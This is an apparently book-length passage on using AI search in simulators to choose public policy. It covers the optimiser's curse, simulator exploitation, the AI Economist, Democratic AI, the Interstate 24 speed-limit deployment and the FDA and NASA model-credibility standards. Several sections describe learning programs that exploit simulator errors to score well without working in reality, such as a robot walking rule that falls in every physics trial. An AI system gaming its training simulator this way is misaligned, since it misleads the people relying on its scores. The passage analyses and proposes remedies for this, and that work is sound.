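Suppose every rule a town could adopt would prevent 1,000 infections, and the simulator's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 200. If a committee proposes four rules, the best will appear to prevent about 1,200. If an AI tries 10,000, the best will appear to prevent about 1,770. Suppose the town considers a rule worthwhile only if it prevents at least 1,500 infections. It should reject every rule, and with four proposals it will do so more than 97% of the time. With 10,000, about 60 rules will appear to meet that threshold.

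The simulator tends to overrate the rule that scores best, an effect decision analysts call the *optimiser's curse*. The table shows the average overestimate, in standard deviations of the error, when all the rules are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rules compared | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
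| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The curse is weaker when some rules really are better than others, because the choice of winner then depends less on luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three alternatives. The average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because its simulation program contained an error, which a consultant noticed.

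Auctions have a similar problem because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted.

If the errors come from running each rule only a few times, the analyst can correct for them with little extra computation by running the winner again with new seeds and reporting only the new result. New seeds will not help if the errors come from the model itself. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every score towards a prior estimate. For example, if the rules' true values vary as much as the errors do, about half of any rule's lead over the average is error, so the analyst should halve it. This requires knowing roughly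 how large the errors are.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants. When all the errors are about the same size, shrinking the scores does not change their order, so an official who has to adopt one of the rules can take the top scorer. An official who could also do nothing needs to know how much good the top scorer would do, and the winner's curse inflates that estimate.

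### When the errors are not independent

A simulator's errors for different rules are rarely independent. A rule that restricts contacts above 40 infected people and one that restricts them above 41 will behave almost identically in the simulator, and its errors for the two will be almost the same. A search through 10,000 rules may therefore have far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of finding an error that favours a rule. If the errors of every pair of rules correlate at 0.9, the winner's average error is about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 if the errors were independent.

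The part of the error that the rules share does not affect how they rank against each other, but it can still mislead the town. If the simulator overestimates the benefits of all restrictions, every restrictive rule will look too good compared with doing nothing.

Errors also differ in size, which makes the curse worse because the search favours the rules that the simulator judges least accurately. Suppose 90 of 100 equally good rules resemble past policies and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while ten are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The winner's average error is then about 4.7, compared with 2.5 if all 100 had a standard deviation of 1, and the winner is one of the unusual rules about nine times in ten.

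### Simulator exploitation

The optimiser's curse comes from luck and grows slowly. Trying 100 times as many rules raises the winning rule's average error only from 2.5 to 3.9. *Simulator exploitation* can do much more damage. It occurs when the search moves into situations the data never covered and selects actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.

Suppose the town in the small epidemic model has halved everyone's contacts several times, but never for more than three weeks. People obeyed, each case caused 0.75 others, and the simulator reproduces this perfectly. If a restriction lasted longer, people would tire of it after a month and go back to seeing eight others a day, so each case would cause 1.2 others and the outbreak would grow again. A committee choosing between one, two and three weeks would get good advice from this simulator. But a learning program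 that can restrict contacts for all 20 weeks may find that one unbroken restriction scores best, because in the simulator the twentieth week works as well as the first.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how accurate a model can be and still mislead an optimiser. In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, then drops sharply to zero at the maximum. If the benefit peaks at 100 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, a straight line fitted to unlimited data from all doses has a typical error of only about 6. But the line keeps rising, so an optimiser chooses the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that real problems have many more variables,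 and therefore many more regions where a model can be wrong without much effect on its average accuracy.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a method for assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They invented 43 locations and tens of thousands of refugees, and made employment depend on the person and the place but not on the combination of the two. With every location full, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The standard method fits a model to past placements, then uses that model both to choose the best assignment and to score it. It reported gains of around 60%. Published studies that used this kind of evaluation on real refugee data had estimated gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the method would have reported large gains whether or not any were possible, but not that the published gains are false. After they shared their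 criticism, one of the teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a model to fill in the missing outcomes.

Researchers commonly evaluate a decision with the same model they used to optimise it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. All but two used a model to calculate the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision. Zhang and colleagues' COVID-19 study shares this weakness, because they scored their rule in the simulator they had trained it on.

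### A robot that never fell in its simulator

A recent test of exploitation comes from robotics, where researchers can check a learned rule thousands of times. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state 50 times a second from its recent movements and the commands to its joints. Its developers had released a trained version and a 200-second recording of the robot walking, in which it never falls.

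Singh rebuilt the simulator from this recording, and the rebuilt versions accurately predicted parts of it that were not used to build them. Singh then trained a walking rule by trial and reward inside each of three rebuilt simulators, where at most 0.2% of runs ended in a fall. When Singh tested the rules in a separate physics model, the walker fell in all 80 trials.

The rules with higher simulated scores did worse in the physics trials. The three rules that always fell had scored between 3.79 and 5.13 in their own simulators, while a rule trained in the developers' version had scored only 2.07 and fell in just 10% of the physics trials. The three failed rules had led their simulators into states 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' own walking rule did. A network trained only on flawless walking had no examples of falls to learn from.

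Better predictions did not reliably lead to better rules either. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's movements over the next few steps better than the original did, but 13 produced rules that failed to make the robot walk.

These results are limited because Singh worked alone, on a 2017 laptop, and tested the rules in a home-made physics model rather than on a real robot. Formal tests of whether any measure of prediction error could identify the good simulators were also inconclusive. But three simulators fit unseen recordings well and still produced useless rules, which is enough to show that a good fit does not guarantee a usable rule.

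The same failure can occur wherever a powerful search is combined with an imperfect model and data that cover only a narrow range of behaviour. All three are usually present when a social simulator is used for policy. Most economic data come from years without a crisis, just as the robot's recording contained no falls.

The analogy is weak in other ways. The robot's simulator was learned entirely from data, while an agent-based model contains rules that people wrote, and a well-founded rule can hold in new conditions, as the one for hungry redshank did. A walking rule also sets 12 joints 50 times a second, which gives a search far more room to find faults than a health officer's weekly choice between two options. On the other hand, people look for ways around a new tax, while the physics of walking stays the same whatever the robot learns. A robot's fall is obvious within seconds, but a government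 may need years to discover that a tax has failed, if it ever does. Social simulators may therefore be harder to exploit, but their users are much less likely to notice when it happens.

### The AI Economist

The AI Economist is the best-known attempt to find a policy by searching in a simulated society. Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce released it in 2020 and described it in a journal in 2022. In their small simulated world, four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year a simulated government sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it shares the revenue equally among the agents. Each bracket has 21 possible rates, so the government can choose from about 1.8 billion tax schedules.

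The agents learn to get as much income as they can for as little work as possible, while the government learns which taxes lead to the best overall result. Training both together is unstable because each change in the taxes alters what the agents should do, and their new behaviour alters which taxes work. If high taxes come too early, the agents may learn that work never pays and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents first without taxes, then with a wide range of random taxes, before letting the government learn.

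They compared the result with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where 100 agents each decide once how much to work, the formula's assumptions hold, and the AI Economist arrived at nearly the same taxes. In the world of wood and stone it did better than the formula:

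| Measure of success | Gain over Saez with 4 agents | Gain over Saez with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality multiplied by total income | 12% | 8.6% |
| Average well-being, with more weight on the poor | 8% | 2% |

The Saez formula performs worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes made the most skilled builder buy less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less even though the tax did not apply to them. The comparison was still fairly favourable to the formula, because Zheng and colleagues used the estimate of people's responsiveness to taxes that worked best in the simulation.

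Matching a known answer in the simple economy is good evidence that the learning program works, but it does not show that real taxpayers behave like the agents, so it is closer to verification than to validation. Zheng and colleagues set the agents' skills and disutility of work so that incomes would roughly resemble US incomes in 2018, but they did not compare the agents' responses to taxes with those of real people. They state that their conclusions are not meant for use in the real world.

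"The AI Economist" claims that its framework avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to whatever taxes the government sets. This is partly right, since the high earners learned, without being programmed to, that they could avoid tax by earning more in some years and less in others. But agents can adapt only in ways the simulation allows. These agents cannot hide income, move abroad or retire early, so nothing would steer the search away from a tax that made real people do those things.

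The winning taxes also depended heavily on details of the invented world. Repeated training in the same world gave similar taxes, but changing the map, the number of agents or the goal changed them substantially. In some worlds, the taxes depended on which agents started near the wood. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that the method adapts to its setting. It is also a warning for governments, because nobody knows the corresponding details of a real economy precisely.

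Later projects have made the simulations more realistic. In 2021 some of the same researchers fitted a model of American states to COVID-19 data, trained simple rules that people could read, and checked whether the rules still did well when the infection rates were wrong. *TaxAI* (2023) simulates up to 10,000 households with characteristics taken from survey data. *LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the learning agents with up to 100 language-model workers described using US census statistics. More data and more kinds of behaviour leave fewer errors to exploit, but each project calculated the benefits of its policies in its own simulation.

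### Remedies during training

One remedy is to search over simpler policies. A rule with two thresholds has far fewer ways to exploit a fault in the simulator than a neural network with thousands of weights, and an epidemiologist can read the rule and object to it, but a simple rule may miss real improvements.

Modellers can also test the simulator under the conditions the chosen rule creates. In the epidemic example, these are mostly long restrictions, so modellers would look for any place that has tried them. If they find that people tire of restrictions, they can correct the simulator and repeat the search, which may then find a different fault. They have to continue until the winning rule stays within conditions they have evidence about. They will often lack that evidence, which is why they used a simulator.

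Another approach is to train the rule in many simulators at once. If people tire of restrictions after two weeks in some versions and after ten in others, an unbroken 20-week restriction will score badly in most of them. This works only if somebody has thought to include tiredness. Disagreement between versions can also greatly understate how wrong they are. The robot simulator's five sets of predictions disagreed more when they were more wrong, but two seconds ahead, only 4.6% of the true outcomes fell within a range that should have contained 68%. The five made most of the same mistakes because they shared most of their network.

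Designers can also penalise a program for entering *unfamiliar states*, situations unlike those in the data. This keeps it away from the simulator's least reliable regions, but the size of the penalty is hard to set. The program will still exploit the simulator's errors if the penalty is too small, and will learn to do little or nothing if it is too large. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the program learned to end each run almost immediately. An AI health officer trained with a heavy penalty would mostly recommend what governments have already done, which may be sensible but could be produced without an AI.

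*Policy-aware simulator learning* changes the simulator instead of the rule. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe it as a game between two players. One looks for the decision rule π whose value *V* differs most between the real world *M* and the simulator *M̂*. The other adjusts the simulator to make that difference as small as possible:

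minimise over *M̂* the maximum over π of | *V*(π, *M*) − *V*(π, *M̂*) |

An ordinary simulator learns to be accurate on average, but this one learns to be accurate where a search could exploit it. Finding the worst rule directly is very hard, so in practice the method repeats three steps:

1. Estimate where the simulator's next-step predictions are most wrong.
2. Collect new real data there, using a program that earns its reward by reaching those places.
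3. Retrain the simulator on the new data.

Dann and colleagues tested the method on standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In five tasks it reduced errors in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2, though in one of the five the average error rose. In another test, they trained rules entirely inside the finished simulators. These rules performed close to the best possible level on all four tasks, while rules from conventionally trained simulators failed on three.

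The second step is the obstacle for public policy. The program took a million steps in the "real" environment, which was itself a physics simulation. A government making one decision a week would need about 19,000 years to match that, and it would have to deliberately choose policies whose effects were hard to predict. Dann and colleagues also note that their guarantee does not hold if the data do not cover the situations a rule could reach. A more realistic use is to build a fast copy of a slow agent-based model and treat the slow model as the real world. This would make it harder for a search to exploit mistakes in the copy, but it could still exploit those in the original.

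### Scoring the winner in a second simulator

Modellers can also take the winning rule and score it in a separately built simulator that played no part in the search. If the second simulator's errors are unrelated to the first's, the new score is fair on average. If the errors are related, some of the exaggeration remains:

remaining error = correlation × error in the first simulator

If the errors are equally large in both simulators and follow a bell curve, the first simulator overestimates the top-scoring of 100 equally good rules by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the two simulators' errors correlate at 0.6, the second overestimates the same rule by about 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations. In the town where every rule prevents 1,000 infections and the errors have a standard deviation of 200, that rule scores about 1,500 in the first simulator and about 1,300 in the second. An official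 could easily take the second score as confirmation that the rule is better than the others, although they are all equally good.

Two simulators may rank 100 rules similarly because some of the rules really are better, or because both simulators make the same mistakes. Modellers therefore cannot calculate the correlation between the simulators' errors from the scores alone. They also have to examine what the simulators have in common.

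Retraining the same kind of model on different data does not produce an independent second simulator. In Bastani and colleagues' dose example, a second straight line fitted to separate data would be identical to the first, so the errors would correlate perfectly. In their refugee test, retraining one type of model on resampled data left the false gains at least as large as before. Docking, which involves changing two models until they agree, also makes the second model a weaker check.

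The modellers should also keep the second simulator out of the search. If the AI looks for the rule with the best average score across both simulators, the winner's average score is still about 2.2 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.5 when the second simulator scores only the finished rule. The second simulator also gradually becomes part of the search if the modellers keep rejecting winners and searching again until one passes its test. A real-world trial shares none of the simulators' errors, so even a small one can reveal a fault that all the available simulators share.

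## What happened when simulator-trained rules met the real world

The *transfer gap* is the difference between a decision rule's performance in the simulator and its performance in the real world. If *V*(π, *M̂*) is the value of rule π in the simulator and *V*(π, *M*) is its value in the real world, then

transfer gap = *V*(π, *M̂*) − *V*(π, *M*)

Modellers can calculate *V*(π, *M̂*) as precisely as they like by running the simulator more times. *V*(π, *M*) is much harder to measure because the real world also changes for reasons unrelated to the rule.

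Suppose a simulator predicts that a learned rule will cut a town's infections by 30%. The town adopts the rule and infections fall by 20%, but over the same period they fall by 15% in similar towns without the rule. The rule therefore cut infections by only about 6%, which is about 24 percentage points less than predicted. Comparing the prediction with the town's total 20% fall would put the gap at only 10 points.

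A fair measurement needs a comparison group, such as these other towns. It also needs the same outcome measure in the simulation and the real world, since a simulated count of infections is hard to compare with results from a town that records only hospital admissions. The modellers also have to fix their prediction beforehand, as in the tests on unseen data.

### A rule that real players voted for

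In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to share out money in a four-player game, then asked real people to vote on the result. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, though in some groups all four receive 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the four.

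Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. In the example below, the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute all of them. The fund starts at 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
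| Libertarian | By number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a player does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but doesn't correct for players starting with unequal amounts. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the example finishes with 8.9 coins but would have finished with 10 by contributing nothing.

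Koster and colleagues built the simulator by training neural networks on games from about 4,000 pilot participants to predict how much a person would contribute next. The simulated players usually voted for the rule that had paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this best predicted how real people voted. A learning program then searched for the rule that would win the most simulated votes. They tested early versions of the rule on new people, added those games to the data and trained again. The simulator therefore learned partly from people's reactions to AI-designed rules, which reduced the opportunities for simulator exploitation.

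For the final test, new groups played ten rounds under each of two rules for real money and then voted. The votes determined how likely each rule was to govern a last set of paid rounds. The AI's rule won all three contests:

| Opponent | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |

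The simulator correctly predicted that the liberal egalitarian rule would be the strongest opponent of the AI's rule, and Koster and colleagues had planned a larger test for it on that basis. The AI's rule won 64.5% of votes against it when everyone started with 10 coins, but 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where the difference between the two rules could easily be chance.

The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It uses only the current round's contributions, so people can plot it on a chart and see what it does. Koster and colleagues also compared it with human designers, training 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paying them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule.

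This is strong evidence that the rule works in this game. But the game takes under half an hour, and players cannot hide their coins or leave for a group with a better rule. Koster and colleagues describe their approach as a research method for designing policies, not as a way to put AI in charge of policy.

### What realistic players added

Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated "rational" players that did not imitate people. These players had full information about how the rule worked and adjusted their contributions after each round to increase their own earnings. In a test of both rules with 736 new people, 57.2% voted for the rule trained on imitations of humans.

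In unequal groups, the rule trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank, which hurt the poorer players too.

A trained rule could beat the libertarian rule, for example, because the learning program was good, so that win would be weak evidence about the simulator. Comparing the rule trained on players modeled on human data with the one trained on rational players is more informative, because both came from the same game, training method and vote formula. Only the way the simulated players decided what to contribute differed, so that must explain the difference in real votes. The test may even understate the value of human data, since the formula for the rational players' votes also came from real people. However, it covers only one kind of rational player,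 and training on players who planned several rounds ahead might have produced a better rule.

When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two rules tied, with 47.9% voting for the one trained on imitations. The rational players were realistic enough for that case. If Koster and colleagues had tested only equal groups, they would have concluded that the human data added nothing, and the rule trained on rational players would have failed when someone used it in an unequal group.

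### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Since March 2024, a simulator-trained rule has set speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Signs on 67 gantries above the road lower the limit before drivers reach slow traffic, so that fewer of them have to brake suddenly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, describe how they moved the rule from the simulator to the road. (They are not the team behind the Covasim study.)

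1. They trained eight controllers, one for each sign, on a simulated seven-mile stretch with a busy on-ramp that caused a jam. All eight shared one rule. Each controller received the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen for the next sign ahead, and picked a limit from 30 to 70 miles per hour in steps of 10. Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey.
2. They tested the rule on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 controllers, several traffic jams and different levels of obedience.
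3. They ran it on live data from the road without letting it change the signs.
4. On 8 March 2024 they connected it to the signs, which it has updated every 30 seconds since.

Separate code places hard constraints on the speed limits the rule can post. The speed limit cannot drop by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next or exceed the legal maximum for that stretch. The code also keeps posted limits close to the actual speed of traffic and removes any single high limit between two lower ones. These constraints leave few ways for a fault in the simulator to cause a dangerous decision.

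The live data differed more from the simulated data than one real day differed from another, but the rule kept working. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of its decisions reached the signs unaltered at the 57 gantries where the maximum is 70 mph. Across all 67 gantries, the figure was about 81% towards Nashville and 87% in the other direction. The 98% also includes decisions where the code had already ruled out the limit that the rule would otherwise have chosen. Much of the time the road is clear, and any sensible rule would post 70. The 98% therefore shows that the system runs and rarely breaks the operating requirements, but not that it improves traffic. The system made 70 million decisions in its first year, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an announcement on a website for researchers, but that total doesn't show that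 it improves traffic either.

There is better evidence that the rule warns drivers well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up on the same system in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*. They ran the old hand-written rule, which the learned rule had replaced, on data from the same 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 miles per hour, the learned rule posted a limit of 30 in time for 88.6% of simulated drivers, compared with 74.4% for the old rule. Both gave false warnings less than 2% of the time.

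Zhang and colleagues scored these warnings with detailed camera data. When they scored the learned rule with the same coarse radar data it uses as input, its success rate was 98.0%. The radar had missed some of the slow traffic, so the rule gave no warning about it and the evaluation did not count the missing warnings as errors.

### Did the new limits prevent crashes?

The evidence on crashes is much weaker. Tennessee switched on the signs on 20 June 2023 and ran them on hand-written rules until the learned rule took over in March 2024. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs with the year after. For the earlier year, they worked out when the signs would have lowered the limit.

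| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the limit was lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The abstract reports a 26% reduction, which matches the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. The total barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so the risk per vehicle probably fell a little.

The learned rule can't explain much of the 14% fall in crashes, because it ran for only about 15 weeks of the second year. The fall could also be chance. It amounts to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next, and two such counts typically differ by about 20 even when the risk stays the same. Errors in the reconstruction for the first year could also explain the fall, if they put even two or three crashes a month in the wrong row. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial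 Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes and leaves out the 12% rise.

Other roads provide a rough comparison group. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), crashes rose by about 19% and 9% on two nearby motorways over the same period, which suggests that something on Interstate 24 helped. But the state had introduced several changes there, including lane-closure signs and better traffic signals on a parallel road, and was unwilling to turn any of them off to measure its effect. The company that led the evaluation had also managed the project.

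Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, studied the signs separately for the University of Tennessee, with state funding. They found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 13.8% fewer secondary crashes, which are those caused by an earlier crash. Zhang and colleagues had reported a 50% drop in secondary crashes for the first year.

Gu and Han also found that the average rush-hour journey towards Nashville took 31.9 minutes in the two years after the signs came on, up from 27.9 in the two years before. Distance driven in that direction grew by about 10%, and journeys had already been getting longer by about three minutes a year. Gu and Han credit the signs with slowing this trend. They may be right, but comparing the same road before and after cannot show that the signs were the cause. The state's report found almost no change in travel times.

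The two evaluations also differ on whether the project was good value. The state estimates benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. Gu and Han assumed a shorter lifespan and discounted future benefits more heavily, but they also put the yearly savings from fewer crashes at $10.1 million, about a third of the state's figure. The state values each death prevented at $13.2 million, so one more or one fewer death a year would change its estimate of those savings by almost half.

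None of these evaluations isolates the learned rule's effect on crashes or travel times, and none measures its transfer gap. In the simulator, the learned rule kept traffic moving better than the old one, but on the road Zhang and colleagues compared the two on warnings and response times.

Tennessee could still compare the rules by drawing lots each week to decide which one controls the signs. The road has roughly 1,700 primary crashes a year, so it would take about two years to detect a 10% difference reliably. Differences in travel time would probably show up much sooner.

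### A hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, researchers put a simulator-trained rule into 100 cars on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly brakes and speeds up for no obvious reason. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) reports that the rule improved fuel economy by about 9% in simulation. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang et al., 2024) reports that a different version saved more than 15% of fuel in simulated traffic with many waves.

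Jang and colleagues could not check the 9% on the road. Traffic varied too much from day to day for a fair comparison between days, and nobody knew how much fuel drivers would have used that morning without the 100 cars. Instead, they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. The closer vehicles varied less in speed and used less fuel at any given moment, as they would if the rule worked. But they also moved more slowly, so they may not have used less fuel per mile.

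The week also exposed faults that a traffic simulator would be unlikely to contain. The rule was supposed to operate in only one direction of travel, which the software worked out from changes in the car's position. When a car stood still in a jam, small GPS errors could make it seem to be going the other way. On another day, a server that supplied target speeds became overloaded and responded slowly or not at all. The team fixed both problems before the last day, when all 100 cars used the rule.

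### Why learned epidemic rules rarely get a trial

Researchers have trained many rules for controlling epidemics but have had little chance to test them on real people. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* notes that most such studies do not even check their simulator against a real outbreak. The paper does, and its simulator's total number of new cases was off by an average of 29% for the UK and 91% for the United States. The two older simulators it was compared with were much less accurate.

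In that simulator, a closure of strength 5 on a scale of 10 halves people's daily contacts, and everyone complies. The rule learns when to close things under these assumptions. The paper calls one learned strategy realistic because its restrictions were about as strong as those governments used, but even a perfect match would not show that the strategy would have worked better than theirs.

The investment game and the speed limits were much easier to test:

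| | Investment game | Speed limits | Epidemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until results appear | Under half an hour | Minutes for warnings, years for crashes | Weeks or months |
| Undoing a bad decision | The next group uses another rule | The sign changes 30 seconds later | Reopening is possible, but deaths are permanent |
| What the rule can do | Divide a fund | Choose one of five limits | Close schools and workplaces across a country |
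| Available comparisons | Thousands of players | The same road under another rule | A few places, which infect one another |

Fast feedback lets researchers repeat a test until chance no longer explains the result. Trying a rule that might be wrong is acceptable when its decisions can be reversed. When a rule has only a few possible actions, engineers can rule out the dangerous ones in advance, as they did in Nashville. But these conditions only make a fair test possible. The speed-limit system met them well enough for the state to compare the two rules on crashes and travel times, but the state has apparently not done so.

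Successes in such settings are also weak support for a rule that closes schools. Koster and colleagues could watch thousands of people play the exact game they were simulating, and then watch more people play under the AI's rules. A health department can't rerun an epidemic that way. But it could test a narrower rule, such as one that decides which neighbourhoods get mobile testing vans each week. If it randomly chose where to follow the rule, it could within a few months compare the number of cases found with the simulator's forecast.

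## How much evidence each decision needs, and who checks it

It would make little sense to demand the same evidence for a learned rule that decides where to send a testing van as for one that decides whether to close every school in a country. Sending the van to the wrong neighbourhood wastes a week of its time, but if the schools are wrongly closed, millions of children lose lessons they may never make up. Under existing standards, engineers and medical regulators ask for more evidence when a decision depends more heavily on a model and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

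### Standards for medical devices, drugs and spacecraft

*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) current standard for physics-based models of medical devices. An engineer following V&V 40 states the question, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. That risk determines how rigorous the checks must be. After running the checks, the engineer judges whether the model is credible enough for its role. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) works through an example in which a model identifies the size of a knee-implant part that engineers should fatigue-test. The engineers still run the physical test, which limits the harm a wrong model could do.

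The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended this approach in its final guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented the guidance as nine steps:

1. State the question, which must be about the world and not about the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Will it resist fracture under the worst load we expect?" is specific enough.
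2. State what the model will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the risk that the model leads to a wrong decision and harms someone.
4. List the evidence that could show the model is credible.
5. Define grades of rigour for each kind of evidence, and choose a target that matches the risk. For a laboratory comparison, the grades might be one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical conclusion.
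6. Explain why the planned evidence would be enough if it turns out as expected.
7. Collect the evidence.
8. Judge whether the evidence is in fact enough.
9. Report on the model's credibility separately from the simulation's results.

Doing step 6 before step 7 makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test, but a company that misses a target can still argue in step 8 that the results are adequate. The FDA does not set a minimum level of credibility.

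FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same idea to AI that produces evidence about drugs. Companies define the question, the AI's role and the risk, as in V&V 40. They then plan the checks, run them, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the AI is adequate. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

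NASA began work on its own standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, according to Babula, Bertch and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. In the current version, NASA-STD-7009B, NASA (2024) suggests a grid for deciding when a team should follow the whole standard:

| Model's influence on the decision | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
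|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other evidence) | No | Managers decide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Significant | No | Managers decide | Managers decide | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate | No | Managers decide | Managers decide | Managers decide | Yes |
| Minor | No | No | No | Managers decide | Managers decide |
| Negligible | No | No | No | No | Managers decide |

Teams then grade the model from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, including the quality of its data, the checks on its code and how well they understand its sensitivities. For validation, a model earns 1 if its design suits the problem, 2 if its results match a similar system, 3 if they match the real system in representative conditions, and 4 only if they match the real system in actual use, across its full range. NASA advises against combining the grades, so excellent code can't make up for poor validation. Like the FDA, NASA sets no minimum.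 Teams choose their own thresholds and must tell decision-makers where the model fell short.

### What carries over to simulated people

A government could adopt much of this unchanged. It could require a specific question and targets that the modellers set before testing. Ye and colleagues' audit for language-model simulations already includes more checks for stronger claims. NASA also requires a warning on any result from outside the conditions in which the model has matched reality, with a statement of how far outside it is and what the consequences might be. These warnings would be especially useful for learned rules, because the search for a rule often leads the simulator into unfamiliar conditions.

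Other parts of these engineering standards fit policy simulations poorly. Pathmanathan notes that V&V 40 implicitly assumes well-controlled laboratory tests. Engineers can run such tests on an implant, for example by loading it until it breaks, but nobody can run them on a country. The FDA's device guidance covers models built from first principles, such as physics, and excludes standalone models learned from data. An agent-based epidemic model has mechanisms, but some are assumptions about behavior, such as "people replace half their lost contacts", rather than laws of physics. Language-model agents are even closer to the models the guidance excludes. A model of a national measure that no country has tried could hardly score above 2 on NASA's validation scale.

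A model's influence is also harder to judge in government. A model matters most when nobody has tried the policy, which is when the evidence for the model is weakest. Officials can understate its influence by calling it one input among many. A better test is whether they would have made the same decision if the model had favoured another option.

### Three recommendations from an AI

Suppose an AI system has searched three simulators and recommends new timings for a city's traffic signals, a change to a region's benefits, and the closure of every school in a country. These would be reasonable requirements before anyone acts:

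| | Traffic signals | Benefit change | School closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm if the model is wrong | Longer queues for a few days | Hardship for thousands of households | Lost schooling for a whole country |
| Who checks the code | The city's engineers | An outside team | An outside team that rebuilds the main parts |
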